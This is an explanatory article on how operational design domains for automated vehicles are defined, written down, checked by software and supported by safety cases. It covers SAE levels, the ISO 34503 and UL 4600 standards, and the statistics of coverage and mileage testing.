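# Operational Design Domains: How the Operating Limits of Automated Vehicles Are Set, Watched, Extended and Exceeded

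## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that engineers have designed a vehicle's driving automation to handle, including the roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic. Suppose a driverless taxi takes a passenger from a downtown hotel to an airport on a dry afternoon, using city streets and a freeway. Every street on the route has to lie within the area that the operator has mapped and approved, and the speed limits have to stay within the range that the engineers planned for. On this ride, the pavement offers grip, the lane lines are visible, the traffic signals have power, no snow is falling, the sun is not shining straight into the front camera, and no police officer is waving cars through a red light. If one of these conditions fails, the taxi may need a different route, a lower speed or a person's help, or it may have to end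 the ride early.

The taxi's declared domain will include only some of these conditions. Much of the ride's safety depends on whether the company chose the right ones and on what the vehicle does when one of them is no longer met.

### The vocabulary of SAE J3016

Engineers, regulators and lawyers mostly take their terms from SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines driving automation as hardware and software performing part or all of the dynamic driving task "on a sustained basis". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers and signaling to others. It does not include choosing a destination or departure time. The word "sustained" excludes automatic emergency braking, which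 acts only for an instant. It also excludes conventional cruise control, which holds a speed regardless of what the car in front is doing. An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole task, and the term applies only to Levels 3 to 5 of SAE International's scale.

Fallback is the response when the system can no longer handle the driving, either because something has broken or because the vehicle is leaving its domain. A person may take over the driving. Otherwise the person or the system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot go on. Stopping in the current lane can qualify, as can pulling onto the shoulder or returning to the depot. SAE International treats driving and fallback as separate abilities because a system may drive competently on a freeway and still have no reliable way to leave it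 after a fault.

The six levels follow from who does which part of the work.

| Level | SAE name (2021) | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
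| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A level applies to a feature, and one car can have several features, such as a Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and a Level 4 parking feature. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it, because the level expresses what the designers intended. The manufacturer also determines the domain, so the domain, like the level, is primarily a declaration of intent.

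SAE International defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These include, but are not limited to, restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. Each feature has exactly one domain, which can combine many conditions, and the feature works as designed only while all of them are met. A taxi whose domain is dry downtown streets in daylight is outside that domain on a dry downtown street at midnight.

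*Setting AI in context* (2022), a case study of how developers describe the setting of an automated driving function, argues that the definition leaves much room for interpretation, both about what makes up a domain and about how to argue that a description of one is complete. Later standards try to fill this gap, including ISO 34503, which ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) presents as a common format for describing domains.

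### The domain at Levels 2, 3, 4 and 5

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and supervises. The feature has a domain, such as fully access-controlled freeways, but the driver decides when to switch it on and off. SAE International expects every Level 3 and Level 4 feature to monitor and enforce its own limits, but does not expect this of Level 1 and Level 2 features. A Level 2 feature can therefore run on a road its maker never intended it for and still meet the definition of Level 2.

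At Level 3, the system must detect by itself when it is reaching the edge of its domain, and a person must then take over. SAE International's standard example is a feature that drives in freeway traffic jams. During the jam, the person behind the wheel need not supervise but must remain able to respond to an alert. When the traffic clears, the car is leaving its domain, so the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. This works only if the software detects the edge early enough and the person, who may have been reading email, understands the situation within the time allowed.

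Level 4 does not rely on a person to take over. If the passenger is asleep when the freeway ends, a Level 4 freeway feature has to reach a minimal risk condition on its own. SAE International accepts that the vehicle may run outside its domain for a while during this maneuver. This is realistic, because a car cannot leave a road the moment conditions on it turn bad.

A Level 5 system has no domain in this sense. It can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions in which a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. A white-out snowstorm or a flooded road would stop it, as it would a person. A Level 5 system can have a geofence (a boundary on a map that the vehicle's program does not let it cross), but only for legal or commercial reasons. SAE International gives the example of a system that can handle every road in the United States but, for such reasons, may not cross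 into Canada or Mexico.

SAE International warns against reading the level numbers as a ranking of difficulty. Driverless airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the Level 4 definition for decades, because physical barriers keep other traffic out and the course never changes. A Level 3 feature that must handle mixed traffic and bad weather on an open road is much harder to engineer. A regulator or passenger therefore learns little from "Level 4" alone. An accurate description of a feature needs both its level and its domain, which SAE International together calls a usage specification.

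The levels of driving automation were defined before the term "operational design domain" came into use. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of levels in July 2013, and SAE International largely adopted them, adding full automation at the top. The first edition of SAE's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), used the phrase "driving mode". SAE later replaced it with "operational design domain" because it considered the earlier phrase imprecise and thought it left out many relevant conditions. The US government adopted the levels in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy in September 2016. Manufacturers were responsible for determining the level of their own systems by SAE's definitions, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*, and NHTSA, the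 federal road-safety regulator, was to tell them where it disagreed. According to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the British standards body kept the core of SAE's definition of the domain and moved the examples of restrictions into a note.

The newest edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026 with plainer one-line descriptions of the levels. Levels 3 and 4 are now both "automated driving under defined conditions", which puts the domain into the description that most people will read. SAE International also states there that J3016 is not a safety standard, so a manufacturer can apply every definition in it correctly and still sell a dangerous car.

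### Distribution shift

A written domain uses words such as freeway, daylight and dry, which a person can check by looking through the windshield. Much of the software in an automated vehicle instead relies on learned models, which are programs whose behavior comes from examples rather than hand-written rules. Developers collect a very large number of camera images, people label the pedestrians, cars and cones in them, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The finished model tends to do better on new images the more they resemble the training images.

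A distribution describes what can occur and how often. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of objects and scenarios, which engineers think about when they plan a system, from the distribution of sensor data, which for a camera means pixels. The ODD is a fairly high-level description of the first distribution. A phrase such as "freeway in daylight" covers an enormous range of pixel patterns, including those from low sun on wet concrete or a mirror-polished tanker truck.

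The same work also separates the population, meaning everything that occurs in the target area, from the sample that developers have gathered. Even a large sample can miss rare scenes. If a kind of scene turns up on one trip in 100,000, a random sample of 100,000 trips has a probability of (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 37 percent, of containing no example of it. Developers who look for rare scenes will do better than this, but only for the scenes they think of.

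Distribution shift is a difference between the development data and the conditions met in use. It can happen because the world changes, as when winter comes or a city paints its bus lanes a new color, or because the vehicles move to a place where the mix of conditions was always different. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike the development data, such as an image of a pedestrian in an inflatable dinosaur costume. A typical image classifier has a fixed list of labels and will assign one of them to the image, sometimes with a high confidence score, so its output may not show that the input was unusual. Researchers have developed methods to flag such inputs, with mixed success.

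Familiarity in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on combinations of conditions as well as on each condition alone. The training data may include many examples of rain, darkness and traffic cones, but almost none of wet cones at night.

### Two questions about every scene

A scene is inside the domain if it meets the conditions the manufacturer declared, but whether it is familiar depends on the data the developers collected. A scene can therefore be familiar or unfamiliar whether it is inside or outside the domain.

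| | Familiar to the learned model | Unfamiliar to the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the declared domain | The taxi's usual freeway on a dry afternoon | The same freeway an hour after a road crew has coned off a lane |
| Outside the declared domain | An ordinary street one block past the geofence | A mountain road under snow, for a taxi developed in a desert city |

A newly coned-off lane causes the most trouble. The freeway is still approved, the weather is still dry, and a check of the declared conditions finds nothing wrong, but the painted lines lead straight into the cones and the stored map is an hour out of date. SAE International gives a similar example, in which a Level 4 vehicle meets unannounced road construction within its domain and cannot proceed, so a person working remotely sends it a new path around the work. This remedy depends on the software detecting the problem,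 and if it doesn't, the vehicle drives on.

A manufacturer can exclude construction from the domain, as in another of SAE International's examples, a freeway feature. A coned lane is then outside the domain, but the vehicle still has to recognize the cones to obey that limit, and recognizing them was the original difficulty.

The street one block past the geofence raises the opposite problem, since the taxi could probably drive it perfectly well. SAE International notes that limits may reflect revenue and risk management as well as technology, so an excluded street is not necessarily a hard one. Staying off it usually means refusing a trip. *Setting AI in context* takes the strict view that outside the domain nobody can guarantee the system's behavior to any level of safety. That view is right for a vehicle with no driver, because the street may look like its neighbors but have a tram crossing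 around the bend that nobody tested for.

The snowy mountain road is outside both the taxi's declared limits and its training data, and a geofence will normally keep the taxi away. Snow that starts falling in the middle of a ride is harder to handle. Most driving happens in conditions like the usual freeway on a dry afternoon, and so do plenty of mistakes. Familiar conditions only mean that the developers had a fair chance to find the errors beforehand.

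### What a domain needs in order to work as a boundary

In *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for the car industry, Richard Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The domain's conditions must therefore be checkable and match what the system can handle.

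A condition is checkable if the vehicle, or someone responsible for it, can establish whether it holds right now. A boundary on a map and a maximum speed are easy to check. "Fair weather", one of SAE International's own examples, is not checkable until somebody attaches a number to it and names the sensor that will measure it. SAE International also allows some slack at the edge of the domain. In one of its examples, a highway feature that needs clearly visible lane lines meets a short stretch without them and continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead. It asks the person to take over only when a later gap lasts longer. Such brief changes do not necessarily count as leaving the domain, and the system itself determines when they do. This slack is sensible, because a car that stopped driving itself at every worn patch of paint would be useless. But an investigator with only the written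 domain could not tell whether the vehicle was inside it at a given second.

Matching the domain to what the system can actually do is harder. Hawkins traces the limits to two sources. Sensors and perception software fail in some conditions, such as when low, bright sun strikes a camera, and the vehicle itself behaves differently in others, such as when ice lengthens its stopping distance. Developers who cannot show enough safety within the conditions they first chose should narrow them, but this only helps with conditions somebody thought to list. A condition missing from the description may also be left out of testing, in which case the hazard first appears on the road. Hawkins concedes that no published checklist guarantees completeness. He also cites Koopman and Fratrik's proposal that a domain should state how often to expect rare things that fall within it, such as toll booths and police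 traffic stops. Companies would then at least have to ask how many of these their data contains. The airport shuttle's domain matches its abilities with little effort, because walls around the track keep out whatever its designers did not plan for.

At the edge of its operational design domain, a Level 3 vehicle alerts a person, and a Level 4 vehicle performs a maneuver that ends in a stop. The response has to suit the vehicle's location. Stopping in the current lane can satisfy the definition of a minimal risk condition, but a car stopped in a live freeway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. Timing matters as much. A taxi that detects water on the road from fifty yards away can pull over or turn around, but it has far fewer options if it detects the water only once its wheels are wet.

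## Writing the domain down

An engineer who writes an operational design domain has to decide which conditions to list, what limit to put on each, and how to treat conditions that aren't listed. The last decision is easy to overlook, but it determines the outcome in many cases because no list can cover everything on a real street.

### Choosing the attributes

The usual starting point is ISO 34503, an international standard published in August 2023 that provides a hierarchy of conditions for engineers to choose from. ISO calls each condition an attribute and sorts the attributes into three groups. Scenery elements are things that stay in one place, such as roads, junctions, tunnels, school zones and road works. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location doesn't change. Environmental conditions cover weather, particles in the air, light and radio connectivity.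 Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

The developer chooses how far down the tree to specify the domain. Under ISO's rule, listing an attribute includes everything beneath it, so a domain that lists "rainfall" includes both drizzle and cloudbursts. A vehicle that can handle only light rain needs a more specific limit, such as ISO's example of rain below 2.5 millimeters per hour (mm/h). Likewise, listing a zone includes everything inside it except what the developer explicitly excludes. Developers may add attributes that the tree lacks, but they must justify them and say how to measure them.

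Much of this taxonomy came from Britain. Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification known as PAS 1883, set out the same three groups. According to BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), that work informed the ISO standard, and BSI then revised PAS 1883 into a guide to applying that standard. The new version's scope, given on BSI's consultation page *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

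The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group, had published a list four months before Khastgir's. Its *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020) defines terms for companies that run fleets of Level 4 vehicles to use when they describe their domains to public agencies and the public. ASAM is an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes shared file formats. Its OpenODD standard instead lets engineers store a domain as data, using whichever list of attributes they prefer.

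The lists overlap heavily but differ. Rain at 120 mm/h is a "cloudburst" in Khastgir's bands but "heavy" in the consortium's, which apply that label to anything above 7.6 mm/h. ASAM reproduces the consortium's bands in the concept paper that preceded OpenODD. One of ASAM's own examples in that paper defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with droplets under a millimeter across, while the other two lists set the limit at 2.5 mm/h. Two companies can therefore both promise "light rain only" and mean different rates, so a careful domain definition includes the rate in mm/h.

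### Setting the limits

Rain comes in bursts, so its measured intensity depends on the time and area over which it is averaged. Khastgir therefore requires a rain limit to specify both, for example the average at a rain gauge over one minute, or the average across one cell of a weather radar image. The rain at the car may still be far heavier than the average. A wind limit needs an average over a set interval, preferably two to ten minutes, and a separate figure for gusts.

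Some limits also depend on others. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. A checklist handles such dependencies badly. Khastgir presents one sample domain both as a checklist and as sentences, and only the sentences include the exception that motorways are not allowed in rain.

The sample also shows how easily a written domain goes wrong. It allows motorways and two kinds of main road and rules out minor roads, but it omits slip roads, the ramps on and off a motorway, which have their own entry in Khastgir's taxonomy. On a strict reading, the car may drive on the motorway but may not use the ramps to get onto it. The sentence version also permits curves with a radius of less than 1/500 m, which is two millimeters. Khastgir presumably meant a curvature of less than 1/500 per meter, which is a radius of more than 500 meters.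 A computer program would not correct this error as a human reader does.

### Anything the list leaves out

Whether the slip roads are inside the domain depends on the default. A restrictive rule excludes anything the domain does not list, while a permissive rule includes it. In ASAM's example, a blank domain allows nothing under the restrictive rule and every attribute in the underlying list under the permissive one.

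ASAM leans toward the restrictive rule for the domain as a whole, reasoning persuasively that a condition nobody foresaw belongs outside the domain because nobody can have specifically designed the system for it. The permissive rule can also widen a domain by accident. Suppose a company's permissive domain relies on a shared list of rain types that ends at "thunderstorm". If somebody later adds "cloudburst" to the list, the company's domain will include cloudbursts, even though no one at the company changed its wording or tested a vehicle in one.

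The restrictive rule makes short domains useless if it is applied strictly, though. A seven-line domain that does not mention traffic lights, parked cars or pedestrians would exclude all three, so the taxi could never operate. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), a framework for farm machinery, offers a compromise that matches ISO's treatment of high-level attributes. The domain as a whole is restrictive, but each attribute it lists is permissive, so it includes every variety that the developer does not rule out. A developer who lists tractors includes every type of tractor, and adding a cap of 200 kilowatts limits only their engine power.

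This mixed rule is probably the best available, but it makes the domain's limits depend heavily on what each general word covers. ISO defines a traffic agent as anyone who uses a road, including the sidewalk. A company that lists "all traffic agents" to cover pedestrians and cyclists has therefore also accepted horse riders, and arguably a police officer directing traffic at a junction.

### A robotaxi domain and three scenes

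Here is an invented domain for a small robotaxi service, written under the mixed rule.

| Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|
| Area | Inside a boundary on the operator's map, enclosing 40 square kilometers |
| Roads | Paved city streets with their junctions, signals and crossings; no freeways or ramps |
| Posted speed limit | 50 km/h or less |
| Hours | 06:00 to 22:00 |
| Rain | Below 2.5 mm/h |
| Visibility | At least 200 m |
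| Traffic | All road users |
| Anything else | Outside the domain |

On a dry Tuesday at 14:00, a taxi is driving in clear air on a 40 km/h street near the middle of the area. It is within every limit, so it is inside its domain. At 22:20 it is on the same street, delayed by a football crowd. The street is no harder to drive than it was half an hour earlier, but the permitted hours have ended, so the taxi is outside its domain. Snow would also put it outside, because snow has no row of its own and falls under the last one.

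On Wednesday at 17:00, a ten-minute shower drops 2 mm of rain, the only rain that hour. The average over the hour is 2 mm/h, which keeps the taxi within its domain, but the average over those ten minutes is 12 mm/h, which is heavy rain and well outside it. Both readings are valid unless the domain specifies an averaging period. If the taxi hit somebody during the shower, the company's lawyer would use the hourly average and the injured person's lawyer would use the ten-minute one.

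The rain row needs to specify over what interval and where the rain is measured. It could read: "Below 2.5 mm/h, averaged over the last five minutes at the operator's nearest rain gauge, with a gauge within 1 km of every street; a missing reading counts as above the limit." Under this wording, the shower clearly put the taxi outside its domain, because at least one millimeter must have fallen in one half of those ten minutes, which brought the five-minute average to 12 mm/h or more.

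The five-minute period is a compromise between resolution and delay. At 2.5 mm/h, only about 0.04 mm of rain falls in a minute. A gauge that counts in steps of 0.2 mm would show either nothing or 12 mm/h for any single minute, which is no help in enforcing a limit between the two. Over five minutes, one step corresponds to 2.4 mm/h, just inside the limit, and two steps to 4.8 mm/h, outside it. But in steady rain of 12 mm/h, the second step comes after about two minutes, and until then the taxi is driving in heavy rain while its record shows it inside its domain. Rain can also vary over tens of meters, so the gauge may be dry while rain is falling on the street, and the repaired row, though it always gives an answer, can give the wrong one for a particular street.

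### Narrow domains and real cities

Published domains can be much narrower than this one. Khastgir includes the domain for an off-road trial by Britain's Capri project in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Parking and every type of public road are marked "No". The only surface marked "Yes" is shared space, where vehicles mix with pedestrians and cyclists. Most of the questions about lanes do not apply. Restricting the trial to one park excludes high-speed traffic, but the vehicles still have to deal with pedestrians.

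A domain describes the conditions a vehicle can handle, which may differ from the conditions in a particular city. ISO uses the term target operational domain for the conditions where somebody wants to use the vehicle, and current operational domain for the conditions around it at a given moment. In the standard's example, a city council buying a transport service can write down its conditions, and manufacturers can compare their own domains with the council's.

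ASAM gives an example that compares a city's conditions with a vehicle's limits. The city has traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, dense at times, with cyclists, fog and snow. The vehicle drives at up to 50 km/h and can handle medium traffic, sun and rain, but not cyclists. The speed difference alone does not rule the vehicle out, because a slower vehicle can be safe among faster ones if it reacts to them properly. However, the vehicle may not drive itself in that city because of the cyclists, fog, snow and dense traffic.

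ISO is not entirely consistent about whether the target domain or the vehicle's domain should be larger. It says that the target domain will often go beyond the vehicle's domain, and a few lines later that the vehicle's domain can generally be expected to cover the whole target. The first remark is a fair description of most cities with a winter, though a sensible buyer would insist on full coverage. Where the target domain does go beyond the vehicle's, ISO requires measures to reduce the risk. For the robotaxi in the table, the obvious measure is to keep it parked when snow is likely.

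### Domains that a computer can check

People wrote all these domains for other people to read. Testing needs something more exact, because engineers want to sort thousands of simulated scenes into those inside the domain and those outside it. ASAM (2025) released OpenODD 1.0.0 in April 2025 for this purpose. It defines how to represent a domain, a target domain and a current domain as data. Engineers can use formats that include spreadsheets and YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and can convert one format into another. The concept paper had already required every rule to be either true or false for any given scene. A rule in one of its trial notations reads "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain", which a program can evaluate and a city official can more or less follow.

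Volkswagen uses the standard in MOIA America, its self-driving vehicle business. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports that Andreas Richter, the company's engineering program manager, complained that people in the industry still mix up "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios". The company's software checks its list of terms and handles them in several languages, so that "autobahn" and "motorway" can refer to the same thing.

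Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, show in more detail which errors a computer can catch. They turned ISO 34503 into a template written in Pkl, a language Apple developed for configuration files, which tell software how to run. The template has one module for each of the three groups, and each entry has a type and, where it makes sense, a permitted range. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so the user has to choose left or right. Speed limits may not exceed 30. When the researchers entered 31, the program produced no domain and printed the line of the template that the entry had violated. Valid entries produce a file that test software can read, and the researchers turned theirs into a tree diagram for human reviewers.

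Their domain is restrictive. They decided against a permissive version for now because users can get much the same effect by starting from a template of default values and changing a few. That is true, but the template also brings back part of the permissive rule's problem. A default lane width is a declaration that nobody consciously made, and a reviewer reading the finished file cannot tell it from one that an engineer thought about.

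The researchers graded the approach against eight criteria of their own and judged five fully met and three partly met. Pkl has no built-in record of versions, the entries do not link back to the wording of the ISO standard, and checking whether a running test stays within the domain needs further work. The speed entry in their listing has no unit, so 30 could mean kilometers per hour or meters per second.

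An automatic check like theirs compares one part of a document with another. It would have caught the missing slip roads in Khastgir's sample if the template required an entry for them, and a range check would have caught the two-millimeter curve. It cannot determine whether the vehicle is safe at 30, or detect a mistake that is valid as code. For example, ASAM's concept paper shows how to add a condition called "too cold" and defines it as below 20°C in one notation and below −20°C in the other. Both definitions are valid, but a car using the first would not drive on a mild spring day.

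### Problems that better wording does not fix

The robotaxi's domain has a row for visibility, but no sensor on the taxi measures visibility directly. Meteorologists define it as the distance over which a beam of light loses 95 percent of its brightness. Khastgir notes that this definition follows human sight and applies directly only to sensors that work with visible light. Cameras do, but lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, usually uses infrared light, and radar uses radio waves, so the same fog can blind one sensor and barely affect another. The taxi has to estimate visibility from what its sensors can still detect, or take a figure from a weather station, where the air may be clearer. ISO requires developers to define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the domain, but its standard does not cover the requirements for monitoring them.

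A list of separate limits always allows conditions to be close to their limits all at once, which is usually when the vehicle has the smallest safety margin. For example, the robotaxi might be on a 50 km/h street at 21:45 on a December evening, in rain of 2.4 mm/h with visibility of 210 m. Every condition is just within its limit, but the company may never have tested the combination, as with wet traffic cones at night. Khastgir warns developers to consider weather in combination, giving heavy rain with a strong breeze as an example.

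Conditional limits, such as the lower speed in rain, exclude the hazardous combinations of conditions that somebody has identified. Finding these combinations is laborious. Seven attributes make 21 pairs and 35 groups of three, and 40 attributes, a modest number for a domain based on the ISO tree, make 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Most are harmless, and nothing in the written domain marks the hazardous ones.

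Conditions such as heavy rain can also arise after the ride has begun, and no declaration can prevent them. ISO wants the system to forecast when it will reach the boundary, early enough to respond, and adds a reduced mode of driving to the usual choice between a handover and a minimal risk condition. It also lets developers include a tolerance in the boundary, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain. The taxi would then not have to stop for a brief burst, but the tolerance only makes sense if the taxi can drive safely through those two minutes.

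Suppose the robotaxi service gives 5,000 rides a day and rain exceeds the limit during one ride in 500. Ten rides a day will then leave the domain, however well the company drafted it. The company can reduce that number by turning down rides when the weather is doubtful, or by building a taxi that can drive in heavier rain.

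## Showing that the system is safe throughout the domain

The robotaxi's table of limits lists the conditions to test, but it contains no evidence that the taxi can drive in them. A developer therefore turns each row into claims and supports them with tests, analysis or driving records. For the rain row, the three things Hawkins asks developers to demonstrate become the claims that the taxi drives safely in rain below 2.5 mm/h, notices heavier rain and then gets the passenger somewhere safe. A company could prove the first claim and still run a dangerous service if the second were false.

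### From limits to claims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman (2021), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. In his example, the claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, and the argument is that it detects them and maneuvers around them. The smaller claims are that the vehicle detects pedestrians, steers around those it has detected, and stops if it can't steer around them. Each needs its own evidence, because successful swerves on a test track don't show that the vehicle can detect a pedestrian in a dark coat.

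*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) applies this method to domain exits, which it treats as inevitable for a vehicle on open roads. Three claims support the top claim, which concerns the vehicle's response to an exit: the vehicle correctly determines the current value of each condition, recognizes from those values that it has left the domain, and responds with a minimal risk maneuver, meaning the drive to a safe stop. The first of these three splits into one claim per condition, with road type and snowfall as the worked examples.

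The robotaxi's table lists seven conditions, so it would need seven such claims. The eighth row, which puts anything else outside the domain, is harder to support because no sensor can detect every unlisted condition.

### UL 4600, a standard without a pass mark

UL, an American organization that writes safety standards, publishes the best-known standard for these arguments, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), usually called UL 4600. It applies to vehicles that drive with no human supervision. The current edition is the third, from March 2023.

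UL's standard uses "prompt elements", which are lists of topics that the safety case has to consider. The lists are long but deliberately open-ended, and UL expects each design team to add whatever its vehicle and domain require. Koopman was a principal contributor to the standard, and Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, had already conceded that any such list was unlikely to be complete.

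UL (2023) lets a developer exclude a difficult situation on the lists from the domain, but the developer must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create unacceptable risk. In one of UL's examples, the domain excludes snow. Unforecast snow can still fall during a ride, so the developer argues that the vehicle can end the ride by stopping in its lane. The developer must also show, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that city for the risk from these stops to be acceptable, so excluding snow needs much more support in Chicago than in Phoenix.

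Another of UL's examples excludes unpaved roads. A map can keep the vehicle off them, but a paved street loses its markings when a crew strips its surface, so the argument must also cover how quickly the company learns about repaving. UL also does not assume that lanes or markings exist, and its examples include a farm field used for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales in the way. A company whose vehicle needs lane markings must say so in the safety case.

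The argument must also remain true as conditions change. Under UL, these conditions include the environment, the types of object on the road and how people behave. A claim about detecting cyclists that was well supported in 2018 might have needed new evidence once rental scooters appeared on the same streets.

Safety performance indicators are the main tool for catching such changes. Koopman describes them as measurements used to check whether a claim in the safety case is still valid, such as how often vehicles intrude on the buffer zone around pedestrians. For the company that excluded snow, an obvious indicator would be the number of rides that end in a snow stop. If the safety case was based on two a year and the fleet has nine by February, the argument no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

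UL 4600 sets no limit on the number of stops or injuries. UL states that the standard does not define pass/fail criteria for safety and leaves the level of risk that society should accept to law and policy. The standard also does not require particular equipment. UL explains that a vehicle needs no lidar as long as the safety case argues credibly that its sensors will detect the relevant objects within the domain. Two companies with quite different crash rates can therefore both conform to UL 4600. This flexibility leaves room for a young technology to develop, but conformity alone does not give passengers a number to compare with the risk of driving.

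### Hazards that nobody has listed

UL 4600 allows a safety case to draw on other standards. One of them, ISO 21448, addresses harm that occurs when nothing has broken, a subject ISO (2022) calls the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a car may miss a red light because the sun is directly behind the light, even though the camera works properly and the software has no coding errors.

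ISO divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Known scenarios that are not hazardous need only confirmation. For known hazardous scenarios, developers can improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the main difficulty, because nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous matter little, except that searching through them takes time.

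Most of the work is moving scenarios from one area to another. For example, if a test driver finds that the robotaxi misreads wet traffic cones at night, an unknown hazard becomes a known one, and the company can retrain the software, lower the speed or exclude the combination from the domain. If it excludes the combination, UL's obligation applies again, as it did for snow.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 21448 is not enough for Levels 3 to 5, even when combined with ISO 26262, the standard for hardware and software failures. It uses UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to cover what those two standards leave out.

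Developers cannot count unknown hazards directly, but they can count the combinations of conditions they have tested and the miles they have driven in each. Both totals tend to overstate how much evidence they have.

### Counting combinations

In a hypothetical domain with seven attributes, such as road type, light, rain and traffic density, and four possible values for each, there are 4^7, or 16,384, combinations. Simulating them all at ten minutes each would take one computer about 114 days, which is feasible. With 20 attributes there would be about 1.1 trillion combinations, too many to simulate them all.

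Pairwise testing reduces the number of tests needed. The tester chooses a set in which every value of each attribute appears at least once with every value of every other attribute. Seven attributes with four values each form 21 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, for a total of 336. Each test covers 21 of these combinations, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

Pairwise testing relies on an assumption from ordinary software, that most faults come from one setting or a clash between two. But traffic cones in wet conditions at night involve three attributes. The 35 possible groups of three attributes have 64 combinations of values each, or 2,240 in all. Each test covers one combination from each group, so 24 tests cover at most 840 and miss at least 62 percent of the three-way combinations, even if they cover every pair.

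Testing each of the 16,384 combinations once would still be weak evidence of safety, because a system that fails one time in ten in a given combination will pass a single test there nine times out of ten. Each value can also cover different conditions. For example, "light rain", one of four values, includes both mist on a dry road and drizzle on a road with yesterday's puddles.

### Counting miles

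Driving on real roads exposes the system to conditions that nobody listed, as often as they naturally occur, but showing that the system is safe this way takes a lot of driving. If serious crashes happen independently with probability p in each mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. The largest p compatible with no serious crashes at 95 percent confidence makes this probability 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, p ≈ 3/n.

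Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles with no serious crash. The upper bound on its serious crash rate is then 3 in 100 million, or about one per 33 million miles. Suppose also that scenes with a closed lane make up 0.02 percent of the driving. The fleet has covered only 20,000 such miles, so the upper bound there is 3 in 20,000, or about one per 6,700 miles, which is 5,000 times weaker than the bound for the whole domain. If 1 percent of the closed-lane miles were wet and dark, the fleet has driven only 200 miles in those conditions, which is enough to rule out only rates above about one crash per 67 miles.

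| Condition (illustrative) | Miles without a serious crash | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | 100,000,000 | 1 per 33 million miles |
| Closed lanes | 20,000 | 1 per 6,700 miles |
| Closed lanes, wet and dark | 200 | 1 per 67 miles |

These are upper bounds, and the true rates may be far lower. But getting the closed-lane bound down to one crash per million miles would take 3 million closed-lane miles, and at 0.02 percent that means 15 billion miles in total. The evidence is also somewhat weaker than the mileage suggests, because the 20,000 miles may come from repeated trips past the same few hundred work sites, and a hundred trips past one site provide much less information than one trip past each of a hundred sites. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, but companies update their software often, and it is unclear how many of the old miles still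 count after each update.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, credit a 2016 analysis by Kalra and Paddock with showing that road miles alone were impractical as statistical proof. Developers then turned to scenario-based testing, in which they take important situations from driving records, crash reports or expert knowledge and run them in simulation. A developer can simulate a million closed-lane miles in a week, but the simulated cones may not look and behave like real ones to the software. The survey's list of persistent gaps in the field includes poor coverage of domain-specific scenarios and a lack of standard measures for judging scenarios.

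### Domains as probability distributions

Coverage tests give rare and common conditions equal weight, and road testing includes almost no rare ones. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes assigning a probability to every combination of conditions in the domain, so that testers know how much weight to give each result.

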